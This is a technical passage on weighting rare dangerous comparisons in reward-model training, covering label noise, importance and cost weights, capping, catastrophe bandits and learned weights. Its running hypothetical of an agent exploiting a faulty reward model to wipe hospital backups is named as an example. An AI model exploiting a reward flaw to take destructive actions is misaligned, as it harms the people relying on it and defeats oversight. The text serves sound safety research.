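After 500 queries, the team fitted a reward model. An agent then drove the car by simulating many possible action sequences and picking the one with the highest predicted reward. Over ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences (p = 0.0036) or preferences that allowed ties (p = 0.0215), neither of which recorded reasons. The car slowed down for turns and scored lower in the game, but the difference in score was significant only compared with preferences that allowed ties (p = 0.0058), not with plain preferences (p = 0.16).

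Giving reasons took little extra time, 7.9 seconds per query compared with 7.1 for plain preferences. When a second person labelled the clips, the resulting agent stayed off the grass entirely. The study shows that a label with a reason can make an agent safer but reduce its performance. However, danger was common in the study, with an unsafe clip in 325 (76%) of the 428 queries that at least one of the two people answered.

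### Whether such labels act as weights

Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that their labels work in effect like importance weighting, by which they mean that safety comparisons count for more in training. With a label $\mu$ and a gap $\Delta$ between the better clip's score and the other's, the loss is

$$L = -\mu \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

and the comparison pulls towards a larger gap with strength $\mu - \sigma(\Delta)$. When the model is undecided, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is 0.5. A safety comparison then pulls with strength 0.5 and an ordinary one with 0.25, so at that point the label does act like a weight of 2.

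The resemblance ends as the gap grows. The pull reaches zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = \mu$, at a gap of $\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$. For a label of 0.75, this gap is log 3, or about 1.10, and at larger gaps the comparison pulls the scores back together. For a label of 1, the pull never reaches zero at any finite gap. The table compares both labels against a real loss weight of one half.

| Gap | Pull with label 1 | Pull with label 0.75 | Pull with label 1 and weight 0.5 |
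|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.703 | 0.476 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1.10 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.203 | 0.024 |

A loss weight scales a comparison's gradient without changing its direction. The label of 0.75 instead sets a target reward gap for ordinary preferences, while the gap for safety preferences has no upper limit. The argument also overlooks pairs in which both clips are unsafe. Although these pairs belong to the safety group, their label of 0.5 produces no gradient when the model scores both clips equally, and it penalizes any gap between a slight slip onto the grass and a spin across it.

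One of the team's later experiments also fits the target-gap explanation better. They added potholes and other cars to the track and gave each hazard its own label. When they lowered the labels for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 and left grass at 1, the agent almost never touched the grass but hit more potholes and cars. Lowering a label from 1 to 0.98 replaces an unlimited target gap with one of 3.9. It also weakens the pull by 4% when the model gives both options equal probability, but that seems too little to matter.

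The difference matters when dangerous comparisons are rare. If 200 of 100,000 comparisons are dangerous, doubling their influence raises their share of the total from 0.2% to 0.4% at the start of training. Their share might grow later, as ordinary comparisons approach their target gap, but an experiment in which three quarters of the queries involved danger can't show whether that would be enough.

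### How weights multiply labelling mistakes

A loss weight multiplies a comparison's influence on the reward model whether or not the label is correct. Suppose the annotators labelled 10 of the 200 dangerous comparisons the wrong way round. At a weight of 50, those 10 have as much influence as 500 ordinary comparisons with the same gap, and they push the model towards rewarding the dangerous behaviour.

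Wrong labels also gain influence as the model learns. If it separates the safe behaviour from the dangerous one by a gap of 3 in all 200 comparisons, each correct label has a gradient factor of 0.047 and each wrong label 0.953. The total for the 10 wrong labels is then slightly larger than the total for the 190 correct ones. *PORT* (2026) describes the same pattern in direct preference optimisation, where flipped labels increasingly dominate the gradient once the model separates most correctly labelled pairs well, and the model tends to memorise them.

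If the model can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, an error rate of 5% among the dangerous comparisons has the same effect as a label of 0.95, and the gap settles at 2.9. No weight on these comparisons can raise the gap, because the weight multiplies the effect of correct and wrong labels equally. A gap of 2.9 is more than enough to meet the hospital agent's target of one wipe per million when β is 0.1. When β is 1, the target requires a gap of 9.2, which would need an error rate of about one in 10,000.

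Errors scattered at random over a whole dataset do less harm than one might expect. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced training labels with random ones, safety accuracy on RewardBench stayed at 74% or higher unless every label was random. Weighting makes this robustness less likely because it gives a few hundred labels the influence of thousands, leaving fewer to average out the mistakes. The mistakes may also not be random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and a long plan with a hidden dangerous step is likely to come from such a prompt.

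Kazantzidis and colleagues compared the two situations by corrupting answers on purpose. When they randomly changed 60% of the answers to non-critical queries, in which both clips were safe, the car lost some of its score but still stayed almost entirely off the grass, while the versions without reasons got much worse. Errors in critical queries, where at least one clip was unsafe, were far more damaging. The method showed some resistance up to an error rate of 10%, but it broke down once more than 15% of the critical answers were wrong. If the mix of queries matched the 428 described above, the car stayed almost entirely off the grass with about 62 wrong non-critical answers, but the method broke down beyond about 49 wrong critical ones.

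Their two labellers disagreed on 2% of the critical queries that both answered and 23% of the non-critical ones. A car on grass is easy to see, though, and judgements about text are less consistent. In Ji and colleagues' project, agreement between any two of the groups involved, which included crowdworkers, researchers and the language model GPT-4, was between 82% and 88%. The human quality team accepted a batch if no more than 15% of a sample failed.

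### Checking the labels that carry the most weight

Dangerous comparisons are so few that a developer can label each one several times. Labelling each of the 200 comparisons five times takes 1,000 labels, 1% of the number needed to label the whole dataset once. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time and a majority of five 0.1%. The expected number of comparisons labelled wrongly falls from 10 with one label each to about 1.5 with three and about 0.2 with five.

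The calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes. In Xing's example of a danger that people rarely notice, labels were wrong 43% of the time, and a majority of five would still be wrong 37% of the time. Such comparisons need specialists, or a record of what happened when someone ran both plans in a test environment. Annotators who see the same suggestion first are not independent either, and Ji and colleagues' annotators saw GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis before deciding.

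Models can help find suspicious labels. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained several reward models on answers they knew to be correct, then compared each new answer with the models' average prediction. If the answer was too far from the average, or the models disagreed too much, the system asked the person to check it again. In a preliminary test with deliberately corrupted answers, the method easily caught clear-cut mistakes.

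*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the correction automatic. It keeps a weight of 1 on every comparison where the model's preference matches the label, and adjusts the weight only where they differ. With 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, a judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained in the standard way on clean labels. With only one label per comparison, however, no such method can reliably identify flipped labels unless the true gap is large, and the required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

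Automatic correction has a more serious problem with rare dangers, because a model's prediction can contradict a label either when the label is wrong or when the model has not yet learned about the danger. If one specialist notices a deadly command that everyone else missed, the specialist's label will look like an error, and the method may reduce its weight when the developer wants to increase it. It is safer to ask another specialist when the model contradicts a label, and to leave the comparison at a weight of 1 until someone has confirmed the label.

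## Setting weights from costs and rarity

A developer can set the loss weight for a dangerous comparison by multiplying two numbers. The first is the importance weight, which is the share of comparisons that are dangerous in the setting where the developer will use the reward model, divided by the share that are dangerous in the training data. The second is the relative harm, which is the harm from a mistake on a dangerous comparison divided by the harm from a mistake on an ordinary one. Both ideas come from outside reward modelling.

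### Importance weight times relative cost

Importance weighting for prediction goes back to a paper that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000 on covariate shift. Under covariate shift, a model meets different inputs in use than in training, but a given input still leads to each output with the same probability. For a comparison, the input $x$ is the situation with its two behaviours, and the output is which one people prefer. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the derivation, which takes one line:

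$$\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,L(x) \;=\; \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,L(x).$$

The left side is the average loss in use. The right side is an average over the training data, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight.

Relative costs come from cost-sensitive learning, and a standard reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a mistake on comparison $x$ does $c(x)$ times as much harm as one on an ordinary comparison, the developer wants a low average of $c(x)L(x)$ in use, and the same step gives

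$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} \times c(x).$$

Rarity affects the weight in this formula only when dangerous comparisons make up a different share of training than of use. If the share is 0.2% in both, the importance weight is 1, and any larger weight has to come from the cost. Suppose instead that testers wrote most of the 200 dangerous comparisons on purpose, and that only 0.01% of comparisons in use will be dangerous. The importance weight is then 0.05, and a relative cost of 1,000 gives a weight of 50. A developer who multiplied the cost by 500 because only one training comparison in 500 is dangerous would get a weight of 500,000.

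"In use" needs care, because a reward model mostly scores what the policy produces during training, and the policy keeps changing. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied importance weights to the Bradley-Terry loss for this reason. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote the responses in the dataset and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the current policy, their weight is

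$$w(x,A,B) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B\mid x)}.$$

The probability that people prefer A to B appears above and below the line and cancels.

The hospital agent's faulty reward model led it to wipe the backups 31% of the time, up from 0.2% in the data. The formula gives a weight of about 164 to a comparison between asking what to delete and wiping the backups, and 0.15 to one between asking and deleting temporary files. Retraining would then concentrate on the mistake that the policy had learned to exploit. But once the policy has stopped wiping backups, the formula gives those comparisons a weight close to zero, and the next round of retraining could undo the correction. A developer can guard against this by setting a minimum weight for dangerous comparisons.

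Ackermann and colleagues tested their method on summaries, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. Policies trained in the ordinary way from a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model once with weights raised this to 71.4%, and retraining it twice raised it to 73.6%.

The weights probably explain little of that. The team raised them to the power 0.001 for stability, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the policy's penalty to measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The experiment shows that importance weights can be added to a reward model's loss without harming performance, but it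 barely tests large weights.

The other way to reduce the mismatch is to collect comparisons closer to what the policy produces. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) recommends this on theoretical grounds but doesn't derive how many to collect.

### Weighting a pair whoever wins

A weight can depend only on the pair, or it can also depend on which behaviour won. These have very different effects.

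Suppose people prefer A to B with true probability $p$, and the model predicts $q$. If the comparison gets weight $w$ whoever wins, its expected loss and the slope of that loss are

$$w\,\big[-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\big], \qquad w\,\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is zero at $q=p$ for every positive $w$, so raising the weight makes the loss curve steeper but doesn't move its minimum. If the model can represent the true probability for every pair at once, it can minimize the loss on every pair, and no choice of positive weights changes the ideal model. Tian (2024) proves more generally, in *Lecture 3*, that the true model has the lowest expected log loss whatever the distribution of inputs.

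*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the model can represent the truth and there is enough data, no method beats equal weights by more than a constant factor, even when the inputs in use differ from those in training. Its error bound for importance weighting is larger than its bound for equal weights. The paper also argues that modern networks are expressive enough to come close to representing the truth, which would make weighting pairs pointless for most developers.

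That argument is weaker for reward models than it looks. For logistic regression, the number of examples the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters. Even a final layer with 4,096 inputs would require around 280 trillion comparisons, ignoring constant factors. Ge and colleagues admit that this threshold may be much higher than necessary, but the theorem clearly does not cover large networks trained on 100,000 comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model also gives each behaviour a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, however large the network is. Ge and colleagues show that when the model cannot represent the truth, fitting with equal weights can converge to the wrong answer in cases where importance weighting converges to the right one.

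A simplified example shows what weights do in that case. Suppose a reward model can only tell quick plans from slow ones. In ordinary comparisons people prefer the quick plan 80% of the time, and in dangerous ones 1% of the time. The best the model can do is predict the weighted average of the two rates for every comparison, so changing the weight only moves that average. With 200 dangerous comparisons in 100,000, the average is 79.8% at a weight of 1 and 67% at a weight of 100. Above a weight of about 305 it drops below 50%, and the model scores slow plans higher everywhere, including in the ordinary comparisons where people usually prefer quick ones.

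Regularisation, meaning any pressure that keeps scores small, is another way for weights on pairs to matter. Suppose all 200 dangerous comparisons share one reward gap $\Delta$, every label favours the safe behaviour, and training adds a penalty of $50\Delta^2$ to the total loss. Training stops where the pull of the labels balances the penalty:

$$200\,w\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = 100\,\Delta.$$

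The gap is 0.67 at a weight of 1, 2.13 at a weight of 10 and 3.91 at a weight of 100. Each tenfold increase in the weight therefore adds only 1.4 to 1.8 to the gap here.

A small dataset can have a similar effect when the learning method simplifies aggressively. Elkan describes how, when all classes but one are rare, decision trees get pruned to a single node that always predicts the common class. Giving the rare classes more weight can prevent this. Stopping reward model training after one pass through the data also favours whatever is common, although no pruning is involved.

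### Weighting the winner

Now let the comparison have weight $w_1$ when A wins and $w_2$ when B wins. The expected loss is $-w_1\,p\log q - w_2(1-p)\log(1-q)$, and setting its slope to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

The ideal prediction has changed, so neither more data nor a bigger network will undo the change. With a ratio of 10, every reward gap grows by log 10, or 2.30.

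| True rate of preferring A | Fitted rate at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 30% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

Elkan's work explains when someone would want this. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cost of predicting class $i$ when the truth is class $j$. Predicting class 1 has the lower expected cost when its probability is at least

$$p^* = \frac{c_{10}-c_{00}}{(c_{10}-c_{00})+(c_{01}-c_{11})}.$$

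If wrongly choosing B costs 10, wrongly choosing A costs 1 and correct choices cost nothing, the threshold for choosing A is 1/11. The reward model in the table likewise scores A above B whenever the true rate is above 1/11. Elkan proves that multiplying the weight of the negative examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$, which is 1/10 here, makes a classifier with the usual threshold of one half act as if its threshold were $p^*$.

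Elkan proves the rule but advises against relying on it. He argues that rebalancing changes little in standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners, and recommends training on the unmodified data, then applying the cost threshold to the predicted probabilities. He didn't study neural networks, but the equivalent for reward models is to fit preferences with equal weights and subtract a penalty from the scores of behaviours known to be dangerous. This requires a way to recognise those behaviours when the policy produces them.

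### A rule that weights the winner by accident

Giving more weight to comparisons whose rejected response is dangerous makes the weight depend on the label, which can change the fitted preference rate. Suppose 200 people compare listing the largest files with wiping the backups, and 180 prefer listing. Those 180 comparisons each get a weight of 10 because the rejected behaviour is dangerous, while the other 20 each get a weight of 1 because the rejected behaviour is safe. The weighted votes are 1,800 to 20, so the fitted rate of preferring listing rises from 90% to 98.9%. If every comparison involving the wipe got a weight of 10, the weighted votes would be 1,800 to 200 and the rate would stay at 90%.

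If the weight always equals the cost of the rejected behaviour, A's win has weight $c_B$ and B's win has weight $c_A$, so the reward gap between A and B changes by $\log c_B - \log c_A$. The developer would get the same result by fitting the model with equal weights and then subtracting the natural log of each behaviour's cost from its score. A cost of 10 lowers a score by 2.3, and a cost of 10,000 lowers it by 9.2.

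The policy can change much more than the weight suggests. Under the standard objective, with penalty strength $\beta$, lowering a behaviour's score by $\log c$ divides its odds by $c^{1/\beta}$. A cost of $c = 10$ therefore divides the odds by 10 when $\beta$ is 1 and by ten billion when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Sometimes a developer wants this. In Xing's example of a rarely noticed danger, people pick the safe behaviour only 57% of the time, and a ratio of 10 would raise the fitted rate to 93%. But the penalty falls on every behaviour marked as dangerous. If someone marks a harmless command by mistake, the model learns to reject a useful action, and the people who preferred it have a tenth of the influence they should have.

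The extreme version is to discard comparisons in which the dangerous behaviour won, which sets $w_2$ to zero and makes the ideal gap infinite. This filtering removes the evidence about how often people disagree, though developers may think of it as cleaning the data. A finite ratio instead shifts the gap by a known amount, which the developer can subtract later.

### The price in precision

Large weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. Survey statisticians measure this with a formula from Leslie Kish, which Q Research Software's *Kish's Effective Sample Size Formula* gives as

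$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of examples when all weights are equal. If 200 of 100,000 comparisons have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weights sum to 101,800 and their squares sum to 119,800, so the effective sample size is about 86,500.

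| Weight on the 200 dangerous comparisons | Their share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 86,500 |
| 50 | 9.1% | 20,100 |
| 100 | 16.7% | 6,800 |
| 499 | 50% | 800 |

The first tenfold increase in the weight reduces the effective sample size by 13.5%, and the second removes most of what remains. As the weight grows without limit, the effective sample size falls towards 200, because only the dangerous comparisons then count.

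These figures describe the precision of the weighted average over the whole dataset. If the network can fit ordinary and dangerous comparisons separately, it still has 99,800 ordinary comparisons and 200 dangerous ones, so a weight of 100 doesn't delete 93,000 ordinary comparisons. But the training signal as a whole, and any weighted validation loss, now depends heavily on the quirks of the 200 dangerous examples.

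Kish's formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistical language R, notes that weighting can raise or lower the variance, depending on how the weights arise. Dangerous comparisons probably differ from ordinary ones in how noisy their losses are, so the table is only a rough warning.

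Large weights also weaken the guarantees from learning theory. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the gap between the fitted model and the best possible one grows in proportion to the largest weight. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives guarantees based on the average squared weight instead, which hold even when the weights have no upper limit. In the running example, a weight of 100 becomes 83 when the weights are rescaled to average 1, but the average squared weight is only 14.6. Kish's formula reduces the effective size of the dataset by the same factor of 14.6.

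### Capping and normalising

A few extreme weights can cause most of the loss in effective sample size. Suppose 190 of the dangerous comparisons have a weight of 10 and the ten most severe have a weight of 1,000. Those ten carry 9% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 1,200. Capping all weights at 100 raises it to about 48,200. The cap makes the fit more stable but biases it, because the ten severe comparisons now have a tenth of the weight implied by their estimated cost.

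Shimodaira proposed raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, 100 becomes 10 and 10 becomes 3.2, so unlike a cap, this method also shrinks moderate weights. Kimura and Hino describe a third option, replacing $w$ with $w/(1-\lambda+\lambda w)$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, a weight of 100 becomes 9.2, a weight of 10 becomes 5.3 and a weight of 1 stays at 1.

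A plain cap on the weights seems the best default for dangerous comparisons. It leaves most weights at the values the developer chose, and anyone can see which comparisons it affected.

Normalising means dividing the weights by their average. Without it, a weight of 100 on the dangerous comparisons raises the total weight by 20%, which can act like a higher learning rate and a weaker penalty on large scores. Normalising over the whole dataset fixes this and doesn't change the shares or the effective sample size.

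Normalising within each batch reduces the relative weight of dangerous comparisons. In a batch of 64 with one dangerous comparison at a weight of 100 and the rest at 1, dividing by the batch average gives the dangerous comparison a weight of 39 and each ordinary one 0.39. Ordinary comparisons keep a weight of 1 in the seven batches out of eight that contain no dangerous comparison. Over the whole run, a dangerous comparison therefore gets about 40 times the average weight of an ordinary one, instead of 100 times.

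*Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (Metelli, Russo and Restelli, 2025) analyses these corrections for a related problem, estimating how well one policy would do from another policy's data. Plain importance weights give estimates that are right on average but occasionally far off. Capping or normalising the weights makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. The paper also proves that no estimator can avoid the underlying difficulty, using a rare outcome that may never appear in the sample, in which case no method can learn anything about it. If a danger appears on average once in 100,000 comparisons, a dataset of that size has a 37% chance of containing no example to weight.

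### Bandit learning with catastrophes

*Online Learning 2*, a post on bandit learning with catastrophes, shows theoretically that capping the loss from a catastrophe can have no downside. The post describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's and builds on Paul Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016).

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes how well it does. Here each arm is a complete way of behaving, and the learner tries the arms on different inputs. On input $x$, arm $i$ earns a reward $R(x,i)$ between 0 and $b$ and carries a risk of catastrophe $C(x,i)$. Its payoff is

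$$M(x,i) = R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. If $\tau$ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units. The learner first explores in simulation, or with people inspecting its choices, so mistakes do no harm. Then it commits to one arm. It succeeds if, with high probability, the average payoff of that arm is within $\epsilon$ of the best.

Payoffs range from $b$ down to $-1/\tau$. The number of trials a standard algorithm needs grows with the square of that range, so a tolerance of one in a million requires roughly a trillion trials. Most would be uneventful because dangerous inputs are rare.

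Taylor's idea needs three further assumptions:

- The learner knows $p(x)$, how often each input will occur in use.
- For each arm it has a guess $\hat q_i(x)$ about which inputs are dangerous, and the guess contains a grain of truth. It gives every input at least $1/a$ of the probability that the input has under the true distribution of that arm's catastrophes.
- At least one arm never risks a catastrophe on any input.

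The learner estimates the reward on ordinary inputs drawn from $p$ and the risk on suspicious inputs $x'$ drawn from $\hat q_i$. The penalty for each suspicious input is

$$\min\left( a(\epsilon+b),\;\; \frac{p(x')}{\hat q_i(x')}\cdot\frac{C(x',i)}{\tau} \right).$$

The first term is the cap, and the second is the weight from the start of this section, written as an importance weight times a cost. The importance weight is small for inputs that the learner samples more often than they will occur.

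The cap never changes which arms are good enough to choose. A risk-free arm has a payoff of at least 0, so any arm within $\epsilon$ of the best has a payoff above $-\epsilon$. Its reward is at most $b$, so its average capped penalty is below $\epsilon+b$. The grain of truth guarantees that any arm with a real average penalty of at least $\epsilon+b$ also has a capped average of at least $\epsilon+b$, which rules it out. For every remaining arm, the capped and real averages are equal. The chosen arm's average risk is therefore below $\tau(\epsilon+b)$.

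The number of trials now grows with the square of $b + a(\epsilon+b)$ instead of $b+1/\tau$. With $b=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $a=100$ and a tolerance $\tau$ of one in a million, the range falls from about 1,000,001 to 111, and the number of trials falls by a factor of about 80 million. One of the post's contributors says in a comment below it that even the squared dependence on $a$ is almost certainly unnecessary.

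All of the saving comes from knowing roughly which inputs cause catastrophes. If the learner didn't know this and used $p$ as its guess, an arm that causes a catastrophe once in a million inputs could need an $a$ of a million, and the saving would disappear. The post calls these requirements "very tricky to meet", since the guess has to contain a grain of truth for every arm.

The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to reward models. A reward model shares its parameters across all behaviours, so capping the weight on one comparison changes the fit on others, whereas the bandit learner measures each arm separately. The bandit learner also observes the risk directly, which preference labels don't allow because they record only which behaviour people liked better. The cap in the proof applies to a penalty on expected payoff, not to a multiplier on the Bradley-Terry loss. The proof also assumes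 a fixed list of arms, but a policy can find unlisted behaviours during training.

The reasoning behind the cap does carry over. The cost assigned to a catastrophe has to be high enough that a safe alternative is always preferred, and raising it further only adds noise. Lin and Brown's threshold for unsafe steps is based on the same reasoning.

### When the harm is unbounded or disputed

An infinite cost is useless in practice. In Elkan's formula, an infinite cost for missing a danger makes the threshold zero, so the system must treat any action that might be dangerous as dangerous, and an agent that follows this rule never deletes anything. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies bandits with unbounded rewards, where a single action can do irreparable damage, and lets the learner abstain. Abstaining is sensible when an agent can stop and ask, but a loss weight still has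 to be finite.

A developer can avoid putting a number on the harm of a catastrophe by choosing a tolerable rate and finding the weight that achieves it. In the hospital example, the target of one wipe per million needs a reward gap of 9.2 times $\beta$. In the regularised model above, with its shared gap and penalty of $50\Delta^2$, this takes a pair weight of 1.6 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 45,500 when $\beta$ is 1. The larger weight suggests that weighting is the wrong tool when $\beta$ is 1, since applying it to only 200 comparisons would give an effective sample size of about 205.

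A developer who does estimate costs should measure every outcome from the same starting point. Elkan gives a counterexample from a dataset on bank loans, whose table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to the two correct decisions. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so the two entries for refusals should be equal. The missed profit should instead appear as a gain from lending to a good customer. The mistake leaves the threshold at 1/6 because the differences between outcomes happen to be right, but it makes the totals wrong. A more harmful version would be to assign a cost of 1,000 to wiping the backups and also a gain of 1,000 to leaving them alone, which counts the same harm twice.

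Costs can also vary within a category. In Elkan's example of card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and refusing an honest one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%. The threshold falls to 4% for $1,000 and 2% for $10,000. It levels off because the benefit of approving an honest payment also grows with the amount. Similarly, an agent's most dangerous commands may be the most useful ones when they are appropriate, and a severity scale that records only harm would leave out that benefit.

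Disagreement about the size of a harm matters less if the developer treats it as uncertainty. Suppose two equally credible experts estimate the relative harm of a mistake at 100 and 10,000. Because expected loss is proportional to harm, the developer should use the arithmetic mean, 5,050, rather than the geometric mean, 1,000. But extreme estimates dominate this average. A 1% chance that the harm is 1,000,000 adds 10,000, about twice the experts' average.

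A cap settles many such disputes, since both experts' figures may lie above it. If they don't, the developer can train a model at each end of the disputed range and compare the two on held-out dangerous and ordinary comparisons. If both models reach the required gap and have the same ordinary accuracy, the experts don't need to agree. If only the model with the higher weight reaches the gap, and its ordinary accuracy is visibly lower, the experts disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safety. An automatic search for weights would still depend on that choice, but the choice would be hidden in the search objective.

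## Learning the weights from data or from the worst cases

A developer can let an algorithm choose the weights instead of setting them by hand. Some methods adjust the weights until the trained model does well on a small, trusted set of target comparisons. Others need no target set and shift weight during training towards whatever currently has the highest loss.

### Tuning weights against a trusted target set

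Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learned a separate weight for every training comparison of a reward model. Their method uses the metagradient, which is the derivative of the trained model's loss on the target set with respect to each training weight. It estimates how the target loss would have changed if one comparison had counted slightly more. The procedure has five steps:

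1. Give every training comparison a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted Bradley-Terry loss for one segment, usually a tenth of a full run.
3. Measure the loss on the target set, and differentiate back through the segment's training steps to get the metagradient.
4. Raise the weights that would lower the target loss and reduce the weights that would increase it, but never below zero.
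5. Continue training with the new weights. After the last segment, reset the model but keep the weights, and repeat for several full runs.

The metagradient has a simple form if the segment is a single step of gradient descent. With learning rate $\epsilon$, the step subtracts $\epsilon\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i$ from the parameters, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on comparison $i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\epsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}\cdot\nabla \ell_i.$$

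A comparison gains weight if learning from it also lowers the target loss. If the target is dangerous comparisons, the method could therefore raise the weight of any comparison that helps the reward model judge them, even if nobody had labelled it dangerous. But looking only one step ahead works poorly. Driss and colleagues found that very short segments significantly harmed the results.

The main experiment used a reward model with half a billion parameters, trained on 155,577 votes from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. The target was 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. On a separate test set of the same size, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than with equal weights. TRAK, the best of the methods that select comparisons instead of weighting them, gave a loss of 0.619.

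The 15% figure implies a loss of about 0.68 with equal weights, which is barely better than guessing. The loss had a lot of room to improve because the votes came from general chat, unlike the target. A developer whose model already ranks dangerous comparisons well should expect a smaller gain.

The weights can be tuned for any differentiable measure of the trained model, which may be the method's most useful property for rare dangers. Driss and colleagues tried to make the reward model's average scores rank language models in the same order as human votes. The rank correlation was 0.541 with equal weights and 0.625 with weights tuned for ranking. Training the reward model directly on the ranking measure gave only 0.325. A developer could similarly tune the weights for the reward gap that the policy needs, instead of for average loss, though the team did not try anything like this.

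All seven authors are affiliated with Arena or Hiddenweights, so they have a commercial interest in the method. Arena also supplied the training votes.

### What the target leaves out

Wang and colleagues also derived one weight per training pair for their 9-billion-parameter reward model, but they estimated all the weights at once from a model they had already trained. They sampled many slightly altered versions of that model and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on groups of benchmark comparisons. If versions with a lower loss on a training pair also tend to have a lower loss on a benchmark group, extra weight on that pair should help with the group. The team calculated the smallest overall change in the pairs' weights that would move the benchmark losses in the desired direction, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and retrained the model.

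Their first target had three numbers, one for each difficulty level of RM-Bench. It specified a lower loss on hard comparisons, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, and a higher loss on easy ones, where the better response has those features. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. In this run, the model largely stopped favouring answers to harmless but alarming requests. When the refusal was the longer or more formatted response, its accuracy at preferring refusals to harmful requests also fell, from 99.1% to 92.8%.

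A second target had a separate number for each difficulty level in each of five subjects, including the two kinds of safety request. Accuracy on the alarming but harmless requests then fell by 1.7 points instead of 44, but the gain on hard comparisons shrank from 14.2 to 10.2 points, and the loss on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. The team used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

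For rare dangers, the target should include dangerous comparisons, ordinary comparisons, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Otherwise, weights that make the model refuse almost everything can improve the target score.

Negative weights are another hazard because they swap a pair's label. The second target gave 18.1% of training pairs a negative weight. At that rate, 36 of 200 dangerous comparisons would teach the model to prefer the dangerous behaviour. Driss and colleagues avoid this by keeping weights from going below zero.

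In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned one weight for each of five datasets. They trained a 12-billion-parameter reward model to predict ratings, so they did not use the Bradley-Terry loss. The initial weights come from the formula $e^{u-\gamma q}$, where $u$ is the model's uncertainty about an example, $q$ is the model's disagreement with the label, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a trusted validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the initial values. With 50,000 training examples and 3,500 validation examples, the average score on RewardBench rose from 85.3 for an ordinary model to 90.2. The ordinary model was also trained on the validation examples, which makes the comparison fairer.

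The initial formula could still penalise rare dangerous comparisons. As with automatic label correction, a dangerous comparison that the model confidently gets wrong would look like a corrupted one. The team compared 1,000 examples that people found hard to judge with 1,000 whose ratings they had corrupted. The formula favours the hard examples because they had higher uncertainty (0.23 against 0.14) and lower disagreement (0.34 against 0.62).

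Learned weights also depend heavily on the target. DORM cut the weight of OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter common biases in judge models, from 0.16 to 0.06, while Wang and colleagues' second target raised the weight of OffsetBias pairs. DORM favoured data from the Magpie family, while Wang and colleagues' method lowered the weight of that data. A low learned weight therefore shows only that a comparison did little for the chosen target, not that the comparison is useless.

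### When the target set is tiny

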